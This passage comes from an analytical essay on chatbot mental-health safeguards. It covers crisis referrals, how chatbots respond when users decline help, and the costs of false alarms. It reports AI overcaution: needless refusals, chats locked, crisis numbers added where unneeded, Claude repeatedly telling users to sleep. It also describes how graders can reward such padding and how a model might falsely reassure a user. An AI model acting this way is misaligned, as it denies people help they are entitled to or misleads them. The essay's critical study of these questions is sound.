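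A trial of this kind also cannot show that a user who becomes lonelier has worse judgement. A lonely person can still understand her situation and weigh her options. If long evenings with a chatbot make her lonelier, they harm her, and the company should tell her so. But adults knowingly accept worse trades, such as a well-paid job in a city where they have no friends, so proof that chatbots cause loneliness would do little to justify taking the decision away from her.

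To find out whether long conversations weaken judgement, researchers would have to vary conversation length and measure its effect. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking participants after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then following up on that night's sleep. A company could offer a break after thirty minutes to a random half of consenting users and after two hours to the other half, then ask everyone these questions at the two-hour mark. If long conversations weaken judgement, the group offered the early break should be less certain of doubtful beliefs and more open to evidence.

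Such a trial would work best with ordinary users. Researchers could not ethically prolong a conversation like the accountant's to see what happened, but they could test whether shortening one helps.

### What length can and cannot show

Without such a trial, length is at most an indirect sign of trouble, and its usefulness depends on how common long conversations are among people who are fine. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve a user whose judgement is seriously impaired, and that half of those 100 pass a hundred messages, as do 5 per cent of the rest. An alarm set at a hundred messages would go off in 5,045 conversations, of which only 50, about one in a hundred, would involve an impaired user, and it would miss the other 50 conversations with impaired users.

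A sign based on content can identify impaired users much better than length can. Suppose repeated claims of being watched appear in half of the impaired conversations but in only one in a thousand of the others, mostly from people writing thrillers. A system looking for these claims would flag about 150 conversations, and a third of those would involve impaired users. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a sign is rare among healthy users, and long conversations are not especially rare among them. Anthropic found people working through trauma, sorting out conflicts at work, discussing philosophy and writing together in conversations with more than fifty messages from the user.

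The logs of delusional spirals are also a reason not to rely on conversation length. All 19 users in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected had shown delusional thinking, yet half of their conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A few very long ones raised the average to about 82. Each user had more than 20,000 messages on average, spread over some 250 conversations. Conversations would often not have reached a per-chat limit, so a system that tracks usage would do better to track it across weeks.

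When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average, and it also tended to run longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the Claude study, most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs escalated as they went on, whereas those in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed level. So a long conversation gives an existing false belief more time to grow. But Sharma and colleagues looked for escalation only in conversations they had already flagged, so their results don't show how often long conversations go wrong.

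For this reason, Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to follow the whole course of a dialogue. The worrying signs are changes over time. For example, a user may grow certain over a week of an idea they first held tentatively, dismiss objections they used to consider, or stop mentioning friends as the conversations run later into the night. A novelist may write about surveillance for three hours without showing any of these changes. Even a careful reading will miss some people, because the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, as Morrin and colleagues note from clinical experience.

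None of these studies identifies a number of hours after which judgement begins to fail. The three hours in California's rule for minors and the two in China's draft are administrative choices, but this is not a serious problem for a reminder that a user can close with one click. Four hours of conversation would be enough reason to ask the nurse once whether she wants a break. Replacing the model she chose, or refusing to discuss her mother, would require evidence from what she had written and how it had changed.

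## Whether redirection helps or abandons people in crisis

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a chatbot should tell a student who intends to end his life that night where he can find help. They disagree about the referral's effect. It helps if he reaches someone who can do more than a chatbot can. If the chatbot withdraws and he contacts nobody, he may be worse off, because he has lost the only conversation he was having.

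### How it feels to be sent elsewhere

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) put this question to mental health professionals and to people who use chatbots for mental health support. Their definition of "refusal" includes both a flat "I can't help with that" and a reply that steers the user to another topic, and they treat the referral that often follows as part of the same experience.

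Researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 of them users and 21 professionals. Participants read accounts of refusals taken from news reports and Reddit, then rated the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to neutral. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) above the short-term ones (3.49).

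The gap between professionals and users is small and could easily be due to chance, since opinions varied widely within each group. The difference over time is more interesting because it suggests that a refusal can hurt at first and help later. But nobody followed users over those days or weeks. The participants were predicting the effects of a refusal, and only 13 of the 32 users had ever received one when seeking support.

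The team then interviewed six users and ten professionals, and concluded that a refusal unfolds in five phases:

1. The user forms expectations. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbots and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend.
2. A message triggers the safeguard, sometimes by mistake. Another man remarked that one drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice.
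3. The wording suggests whose fault it is. A woman felt ashamed when a chatbot called what she had said inappropriate. She preferred the companion app Replika's version, which apologises that it is still learning to talk about the topic.
4. The chatbot recommends help elsewhere, which the user may or may not be able to reach.
5. The user deals with the aftermath, by accepting the refusal, trying a different chatbot or giving up.

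The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend is the clearest case of redirection helping. When it stopped discussing his problem, he was angry and sad and felt he was losing that friend. Later he decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance" and wished he had listened sooner. His first reaction fits Ni and Yang's theory of abrupt refusal secondary harm, but the outcome does not. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

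The woman who had felt ashamed has a disability and saves her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that the 988 crisis line had once checked her location, and she worried that calling it could bring the police to her door. Her worry had some basis, since Tang and colleagues note that American crisis lines may trace callers and send police when they detect an imminent risk. Repeating the number to her would achieve little unless the chatbot could offer something she was willing to use.

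Most of the professionals supported referral anyway. One admitted that a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another argued that a distressed person might misread any reply, so sending them to a human was the safest default. That is a good reason to include a referral, but not to end the conversation there. The same professional described clients who were furious that she had reported their suicidal plans and who told her they would never tell her anything again. She can repair the relationship at the next session, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

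The accounts in the survey were skewed towards bad experiences because people mostly post about refusals that upset them. The participants were also volunteers. The study is therefore much better evidence of how a referral can go wrong than of how often it does.

Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes a much larger study of sudden withdrawal, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two product-wide updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, having announced the launch in advance. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT one.

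An update to the Replika app worked rather like a safeguard. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that companions that used to play along began answering "let's change the subject". Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let existing users return to the old version.

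The reaction seems to have gone beyond customer annoyance. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), posts that described losing a friend or partner were over ten times as likely to mention mental health concerns as posts that didn't. The team also surveyed Replika users about imagined losses. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing a favourite app or car, but they expected to mourn it more, with only the loss of a pet ranking higher.

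This supports the early part of Ni and Yang's argument, that people can take a sudden change of manner as rejection. It is indirect evidence about crisis referrals, because the updates changed a product for everyone, whereas a referral responds to one person's message and can leave the chatbot otherwise as it was. According to Infobae, a language model classified the posts and two researchers checked 350 of them by hand. The model's labels describe what people wrote, not their clinical condition, and someone who mentions suicide on a forum may be worried about another member. People who post on these forums are also likely to be unusually heavy users.

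The comparison between the two updates also cannot show that advance notice reduces the harm, because Replika is sold as a companion and ChatGPT as a general assistant. De Freitas told Infobae that the harm comes from abrupt interruption and not from the bond itself. His data fit the claim about interruption better than the claim about the bond, since users without a bond would have had much less to lose.

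### How many people act on a referral

A referral that hurts may still be worth making if people follow it, but the available figures are discouraging. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Seventy per cent score high, but fewer than 10 per cent go on to the page about contacting the helpline, even though it is one click away.

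In Quebec, a prevention service advertised to people searching online for terms related to suicide, anxiety or depression. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found that the suicide campaign led to a crisis chat at a rate of 1.93 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the anxiety and depression campaign. Many people who clicked on the ads were probably in no danger, so these rates understate how readily people at risk seek help.

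Reaching a crisis line doesn't guarantee longer-term care either. In a 2007 study by Gould and colleagues, which *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* cites, crisis lines gave suicidal callers a new referral to a mental health service. Two to four weeks later, only 35 per cent had made or kept an appointment.

Part of the explanation may be what psychologists call help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) therefore regard an initial refusal as an expected response to a crisis referral. Help negation also makes a simple count of accepted referrals misleading. If 30 of 100 mildly distressed users call a helpline and 1 of 10 severely distressed users does, the company can report 31 calls even though nine of the ten people it most needed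 to reach did not call.

Showing a crisis line number may help even if few people call it right away. Someone may save it for a worse night, or phone a sister instead. The number adds only a line of text, so showing it would be worthwhile even if it prompted just one person in fifty to seek help, as long as the chatbot keeps talking with the other forty-nine.

There is also some evidence that crisis lines help the people who do call. Most of the suicidal callers interviewed for Gould (2025), *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, said the call had helped them. But they had chosen to call, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't. The federal government funded the study through Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the line.

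Many social media platforms automatically gave hotline numbers to people who posted about suicide before chatbots did. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) observed in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that hardly any research had examined whether young people used these numbers.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

If most people decline a referral at first, the chatbot's next reply matters at least as much as the referral. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, using a script with three phases:

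1. A simulated user discloses suicidal thoughts in one of fifteen opening messages, which range from a wish not to wake up to an intention to act that day.
2. Once the chatbot recommends outside help, the user declines, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contains a referral, the user declines again, up to ten times. The phase ends at the first reply without one.
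3. The user asks to change the subject and sends ten messages about medieval history, to see whether the chatbot returns to the subject of help unprompted.

Each of the 17 chatbots responded to each opening ten times, which made 2,550 conversations. Every conversation contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply and nearly always to a named service, so all 17 chatbots passed the usual test of chatbot safety.

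After that, the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help to users who refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 of the ten refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The severity of the user's suicidal thoughts made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Users who intended to act that day got an average of 1.26 more rounds of referral than those who passively wished to be dead.

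Ranking the chatbots by persistence would be a mistake. The table gives other results for five of them. The two middle columns show percentages of replies sent while the user was refusing help, and the outer columns show percentages of conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about the user's safety | Asked what stood in the way | Referred again after the change of subject |
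|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeatedly referred the user to outside help but almost never asked whether he was safe. Repeating a referral gives the user no new reason to call, as with the hundred or more referrals that OpenAI cites in its *Raine* defence.

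Dropping the referral is also hard to defend, because a single "no thanks" from a person in despair is weak evidence of a settled decision. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers. When the user first refused them, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about the user's safety. People who want chatbots to stay in the conversation would like the warmth of this reply, but with it Claude accepted the user's choice of a chatbot over human help. In general, the chatbots that stopped referring users sooner also presented themselves as the user's support more often (a rank correlation of -0.80).

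The measure of persistence is also rather strict. A chatbot that leaves out the number for one reply in order to listen, meaning to raise it again two messages later, gets the same score as one that has given up, because the script moves on to medieval history at once. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest persistence, but it usually hadn't given up, since it returned to the referral in three conversations out of four after the subject changed.

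Neither kind of chatbot did much to find out why the user was refusing. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 173 (2.0 per cent) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. This figure slightly understates their efforts, because in some replies they guessed at an obstacle and addressed it. For instance, they mentioned that a helpline was free and confidential, though that kind of guess would not have helped the woman who was afraid of the police.

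Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in all five pairs the researchers could compare. Most of the change came from OpenAI's two pairs, where persistence fell by about half. The Claude models were already near zero, and Gemini Flash started at the top and fell only slightly. Nepal and colleagues can't say why. Companies may have been training their models to be less preachy, as OpenAI said it was doing when it retired GPT-4o, and the models may have learned to accept a refusal even from people in crisis.

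People who use these chatbots through an app may see different behaviour, because the researchers reached the models through an API with no system prompt. On Claude's website, the helpline banner can appear even if the model stops mentioning helplines, and ChatGPT's router can pass the message to another model. In its published prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic also tells the model not to ask questions that assess risk. Without that prompt, Opus 5 asked about safety in 90.7 per cent of its replies to refusals. The instruction and this result may not conflict, because the study's category included questions about how the user felt, but the prompt could clearly change the conversation.

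The app could also do worse than the test results. No scripted conversation had many more than two dozen user messages, so the study doesn't show what happens after three hours, when a model's training may have begun to lose its effect. The simulated user also had no history and never explained himself. If a chatbot asked what was stopping him, he replied with the next line of the script.

### What makes people more willing to accept help

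Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots could learn from gatekeeper training, which prepares teachers, colleagues and other laypeople to respond to someone who may be suicidal. In a well-known version called Question, Persuade, Refer, the gatekeeper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and connects them to it. Chatbots in the study often asked about safety and were good at referring people to help, but they mostly skipped persuasion, which in this training largely means finding out what is stopping the person from accepting help and working with them to solve it.

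A gatekeeper talking to the student might learn that he won't phone because his flatmates would hear him through the wall. A text service would solve that problem, unlike repeating a phone number ten times. One of the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed proposed asking the person whether he would be more likely to use 988 or a crisis text line. She reasoned that choosing reminds a person that he still has some control.

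Gatekeeper training is a plausible but unproven model. A randomised trial in secondary schools by Wyman and colleagues (2008) found that it made staff more knowledgeable and confident, but that this alone did not lead them to identify more students at risk. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have similarly improved attitudes, on average, without changing behaviour.

The most relevant experiment took place on Koko, a mental health app. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, used software to identify posts by people in crisis. Everyone could see referrals to crisis services, and a random half also went through a short automated exercise about the barriers to using them. Several hours later, those who had done the exercise were about 23 per cent more likely to report using crisis services. If 20 in every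 100 people would have used them without the exercise, about 25 would have with it. The effect is modest and self-reported, but the exercise consisted of only a few automated messages.

A Dutch trial by Van der Burgt and colleagues, which offered a similar exercise to people who had scored high on the helpline's test, had a weaker result. The exercise did not ensure that they used the direct link to the helpline straight away, although they said they were more likely to get in touch later. Help-seeking programmes tend to change attitudes more than behaviour, so this stated intention is weak evidence that they would do so.

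Exercises like these can follow simple rules. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, built one with if-then instructions that match each obstacle to a prepared answer. A language model could respond to obstacles that nobody had listed in advance, but it could also make up a reassuring answer. For example, it might persuade the woman with the disability to call a crisis line by falsely telling her that the line would never trace her.

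### A trial that would measure what users do

None of the three main studies measures whether redirection changes what users later do. Tang and colleagues collected opinions and memories, De Freitas's team analysed forum posts, and Nepal and colleagues used conversations with invented users. The Koko trial comes closest, but its users were posting on an app and had not been confiding in a chatbot for hours.

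A company with a large chatbot could run the missing trial. It would ask adults for consent while they are well, perhaps when they first turn on a memory or companion feature. Each participant would enter the trial when the system first detected suicidal thoughts. Every participant would immediately see a crisis number, which would stay on the screen. Anyone who seemed to be in immediate danger would leave the trial and get the strongest response available.

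For everyone else, the company would randomize two things independently. After the referral, the chatbot would either keep talking about what was wrong or only encourage the person to contact someone. It would also either ask what was stopping them and respond to the answer, or not ask. The resulting four groups would let the company separate the effects of the two changes, which the simpler trial of a short referral against a staged conversation would not.

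The main outcome would be whether the person had been in touch with a crisis service, a clinician or someone they trust within three days. Researchers should ask this rather than the chatbot, because users may not want to disappoint a chatbot that has been nice to them. Crisis services could check the answers against anonymous counts of how many people arrived through each group's link. A month later, the researchers would ask whether the person would tell anyone the next time they felt this way. Ni and Yang predict that the damage from a bad refusal would appear in the answers to this later question.

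The analysis has to include everyone the company assigned to a group, even those who ignored the chatbot's questions. In a trial of eBridge, an online counselling service for university students at risk, King and her colleagues found that students who wrote to the counsellor at least once were significantly more likely to get mental health care. But only 21 per cent of those offered the service wrote at all, and offering it had no effect overall. Students willing to write to a counsellor are probably more willing to see one anyway.

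Comparing users who answer a chatbot's question about obstacles with those who don't can make the question seem effective when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot asks 1,000 users. Of the 200 who answer, 60 (30 per cent) go on to contact someone, as do 80 (10 per cent) of the 800 who don't answer. That makes 140 in total. If 140 of 1,000 users in the comparison group also contact someone, the question hasn't increased the number who do.

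The trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in contact from 10 to 12 per cent. Each of the two variations splits all the participants in half, so the same 7,700 or so people could be used to test both, provided the variations don't interfere with each other. If only half of them answered the follow-up, the company would have to enrol about 15,400. That is feasible, since the Koko trial enrolled 39,450 people, according to Veeva's trial listing, *Brief online help seeking barrier reduction intervention*.

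The people who don't answer are a more serious problem than the numbers. Those who got worse after the conversation may be the least likely to reply, so a version of the chatbot that drove people away could look harmless. The researchers would have to compare response rates between the groups and check the health records of participants who had agreed to this in advance. An independent board should be able to stop any version that does clearly worse than the others, and the company should have to publish the results even if the version it already uses does worst.

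## What false alarms and over-refusal cost

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If those figures are roughly right, nearly all the people screened by a system that looks for these dangers are safe. The system will raise some false alarms, flagging users who are not at risk. False alarms can lead to over-refusal, in which the chatbot refuses or redirects a legitimate request from someone in no serious danger.

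### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. At that size, 0.15 per cent is about 1.35 million people a week and 0.07 per cent is about 630,000, with some people in both groups. The update gave no new percentages, although OpenAI had warned the previous October that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improved.

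The true figures could be higher or lower. The 0.15 per cent leaves out people who only hint at suicide or say nothing about it, but the tools behind the estimate also flag some people wrongly. If they flagged one safe user in a thousand, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.15 per cent. OpenAI gave no error rate, though it acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' deliberate opacity for much of what the public doesn't know.

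A newer figure comes from Ash, an app built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, six of which (1 per cent) contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. People choose such an app because they are struggling, so a higher rate would be expected and doesn't show that OpenAI's estimate is too low.

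### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has one million users and that 1,500 of them are at risk. A detector catches 95 per cent of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 1,425 people at risk, but it also flags 9,985 people who are fine, so only about one flag in eight is correct. This happens even though the detector is fairly accurate with both groups, because there are more than 600 times as many safe users as users at risk.

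The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common real cases are among the product's users. In Ash's 600 conversations, a language model acting as a detector found all six real cases and wrongly flagged five others, so six of its eleven flags were right. Eleven flags are too few to estimate that share precisely. But if the same detector made errors at the same rate among the million users in the example, it would flag about 8,400 safe people along with the 1,500 at risk, and only about 15 per cent of its flags would be right. For the same reason, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects how the share of correct flags changes with the prevalence of crisis messages.

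In the example, the detector flags about seven safe people for each person at risk. If we weigh total benefit against total harm, acting on every flag is worthwhile only when the average benefit to a person at risk is more than about seven times the average harm to a safe person.

### From a gentle question to a locked chat

Suppose the chatbot responds to each flag by asking whether the user is all right. The nurse writing about her mother's death loses a few seconds and may feel slightly watched. If that counts as 1 unit of harm, the question is worth asking only if it does the average at-risk user more than 7 units of good. It would meet that threshold even if it led only one at-risk user in a hundred to seek help, provided that seeking help did more than 700 units of good.

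Locking the chat would end the nurse's conversation. If that is 300 times as bad for her as being asked the question, the average benefit to a person at risk would have to exceed about 2,100. A reliable way of preventing suicide would still justify that harm. But a locked chat may leave the student who intends to die that night worse off, and if that is the usual result, locking it is a mistake however accurate the detector is.

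A company can also use the question to sort the flags. Suppose 80 per cent of the at-risk users and 2 per cent of the others give an answer that indicates danger. About 1,140 at-risk users and 200 others would remain flagged, so roughly 85 per cent of the flags would be right. Alerting a trusted contact would then be much easier to justify. The method fails with people who hide their plans or, like the accountant with the delusion, don't know that anything is wrong.

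Human review is another way to sort flags, but it is expensive. At ten minutes each, the 11,410 flags in the example would take about 1,900 hours to check. With 900 million weekly users, the company would need about 43,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people in no danger.

A stricter threshold reduces that work. In September 2025, the Ash team's language model assessed each conversation four times and flagged it if any result was positive. Clinicians read the 276 flagged conversations that the app's own classifier had not picked up, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. In December the team required three positive results out of four, which left clinicians with 68 conversations to read, 33 of them false alarms. The September sample included 318 conversations that would not have met the stricter standard,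 and the clinicians did not confirm a risk that Ash had failed to respond to in any of them. A sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1 per cent, but the stricter threshold seems to have saved clinicians a lot of reading while missing few such failures.

### How mistakes add up in a long conversation

A system that checks every message has a new chance to be wrong each time. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless messages is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). Over 1,000 messages it rises to 63 per cent, even if nothing about the user has changed.

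Flags on individual messages are also less likely to be correct than flags on users, because a smaller share of messages than of users show signs of danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, about one in 22 of its flags would be correct.

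False alarms are probably not independent, because people tend to keep writing about the same things in the same way. If 100 users each send 100 harmless messages, an average error rate of 0.1 per cent will produce about ten false alarms. If the errors are independent, nine or ten different people will get them. But if one user is a crime novelist whose messages trigger the system 10 per cent of the time, and the other 99 users never trigger it, she will get all ten. A company that counted only how many people got false alarms would report an improvement, from about ten to one, even though the false alarms repeatedly disrupted her work.

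OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests, which could also cause one error to lead to another. If ChatGPT mistakes a novelist's harmless message for a warning sign, it may find the next harmless message suspicious too.

### What the developers' tests reward

OpenAI reported that 91 per cent of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the August version. The reported figure rose from 27 to 92 per cent for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, a year after claiming over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations, the company put compliance in extended simulated conversations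 about self-harm at roughly 99 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model.

These scores depend on what the company counts as success. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its main measure as "not_unsafe", which checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. A chatbot that answered every message with only a hotline number would probably score very well on this measure. The document has no measure of over-refusal. The standard is also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

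Anthropic tests for both missed dangers and needless caution. On single messages that showed clear risk, its three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately between 98.6 and 99.3 per cent of the time. On harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075 per cent and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Those refusal rates are low, but over-refusal is more likely when a request is ambiguous, and an unnecessary helpline number at the end of a full answer presumably doesn't count as a refusal. Anthropic's test of longer conversations also counts needless intervention as a failure, but it combines all failures into one score, so the 14 per cent of scenarios that Opus 4.5 got wrong could be mostly missed dangers or mostly needless interventions.

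Another of Anthropic's results shows why one-sided tests can mislead. When the company gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been flattering users, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10 per cent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus. Someone who saw only these scores would miss that drawback and want every model to behave like Haiku.

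Independent tests have mostly looked for danger too. *K-Bench* (2026) found that current models can do remarkably well when risk emerges over as many as 20 turns, but its conversations are all high-risk. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions. It found newer models much safer, although they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. If companies respond by making models warier of such writing, they will also stop some novelists, and a test in which every user is in crisis can't measure how many.

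A chatbot that rarely gives harmful replies can also be too cautious. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash, an emotional support app, was much less likely than general-purpose models to produce potentially harmful content. But when they asked it questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very low risk, it answered directly only about 5 per cent of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did. An emotional support app may be right to ask why someone wants to know, but a student writing an essay would find it nearly useless.

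### Tests that count needless intervention

Some benchmarks from 2026 are better suited to catching over-refusal. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations and measures refusal, whereas many tests assume it is the safe choice. The company mpathic had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and scored models on helpfulness as well as safety. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. Needless interventions are likely to occur in those unclear cases.

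The broadest attempt to measure these errors is OpenAI's MentalHealthBench. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 53.5 per cent of the benchmark's 1,215 invented conversations are not acute. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them, with scores from minus 10 for harmful behaviour to plus 10 for helpful behaviour. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do the grading. The criteria cover respect for autonomy and whether the chatbot judges urgency correctly, so a reply that treats a bad week as an emergency can lose points. OpenAI found that models still struggle to judge urgency and to ask for the right context.

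The same chatbot can raise false alarms and miss crises. Researchers who tested ChatGPT Health found that crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in certain higher-risk ones, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Changing the alert threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a system that better distinguishes people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

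### Crisis lines where they don't belong

Safety training could teach a chatbot to add crisis hotline numbers to conversations that don't need them. An automated grader may score the chatbot's replies during training. If the grader deducts points for a missing number but not for an unnecessary one, the chatbot scores best by adding the number whenever the need for it is unclear.

Direct evidence that this has happened is scarce, but one experiment shows how a grader could go wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) used a Llama model to judge replies in mental health conversations. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, it marked 55 as still needing one. When asked simply whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, the same model found one in 54. The judge wasn't used to train a chatbot, but a chatbot trained to satisfy it might well learn to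 repeat the hotline number.

The researchers also built an alternative, in which a model extracts facts from a conversation and fixed rules decide what to do. On the one check scored against reference answers, its false alarm rate for crises was 48.1 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for the Llama judge. After the researchers revised the rules and reworded the instructions for extracting facts, the system blocked 16 per cent of borderline but supposedly harmless prompts, up from 6 per cent. The new rules accounted for only six of the 50 extra blocks. The rest came from the rewording, because the model's output sometimes no longer fitted the expected format and the system blocked whatever it couldn't interpret. The clinicians who advised the team were told about these extra blocks and agreed to keep that default. They may have been right, but users would have no way of knowing that a formatting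 error had caused the refusal.

### Claude's bedtime advice

In the spring of 2026, many Claude users reported that it kept telling them to go to bed, a milder misfire that became a running joke. It told one user, "Sleep. For real this time", during a morning conversation, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026). Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" in a post on X. He said that it was "often wrong", that Claude could be "too coddling at times" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models.

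Despite the headline, McAllister's quoted remarks don't identify the cause, and the explanations in the article come from outsiders. Some blame Anthropic's instructions about users' wellbeing, which the long conversation reminder may repeat. Others point to Claude's training, since Claude also gives the advice in Claude Code, a programming tool that largely lacks that reminder system. Noqta adds that Claude has no clock and has to guess the time from the conversation, so it can mistake a long struggle with a bug for an all-nighter.

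Being wrongly told to go to bed does very little harm to any one user, and a short custom instruction usually stops the advice. But if Claude tells someone to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning, they have less reason to listen when it says something similar at 4 the next morning and is right.

A simple timer would at least measure how long the user had been there, and might bother fewer people. Fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row, according to company figures in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), so a three-hour reminder would reach few of them. OpenAI says about half of teenagers heed its break reminders, but it counts anyone who paused or left within five minutes, and some of them would probably have stopped by then anyway.

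### Who bears the costs

False alarms mostly affect people whose ordinary conversations resemble a crisis, such as the bereaved, novelists, counsellors and people who study suicide. Because errors cluster, the same people are likely to be wrongly flagged repeatedly. Someone who talks openly about having recovered from a mental illness may also trigger a system that a more guarded person would not.

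People who can't get other care have the most to lose from false alarms and over-refusal. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9 per cent of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that the median wait for a psychiatrist in the United States is between 43 and 67 days. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 40 per cent of American adolescents with major depression went untreated. Ni and Yang add that some people have no other outlet because they are isolated or afraid of stigma. For these people, being told to "talk to a professional" may amount to being refused help with no alternative. A company can have the chatbot continue the conversation after giving them a crisis line number. Making the detector less sensitive for them wouldn't solve the problem, because people without care may also be at greater risk.

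A false alarm does far more harm if it brings the police. Tang and colleagues cite reports of families who called for mental health help and got law enforcement instead, with marginalised communities affected most. Seven false alarms for every correct flag may be acceptable if the chatbot only asks the nurse whether she is all right, but that ratio would be indefensible if a misread sentence could send officers to her home.

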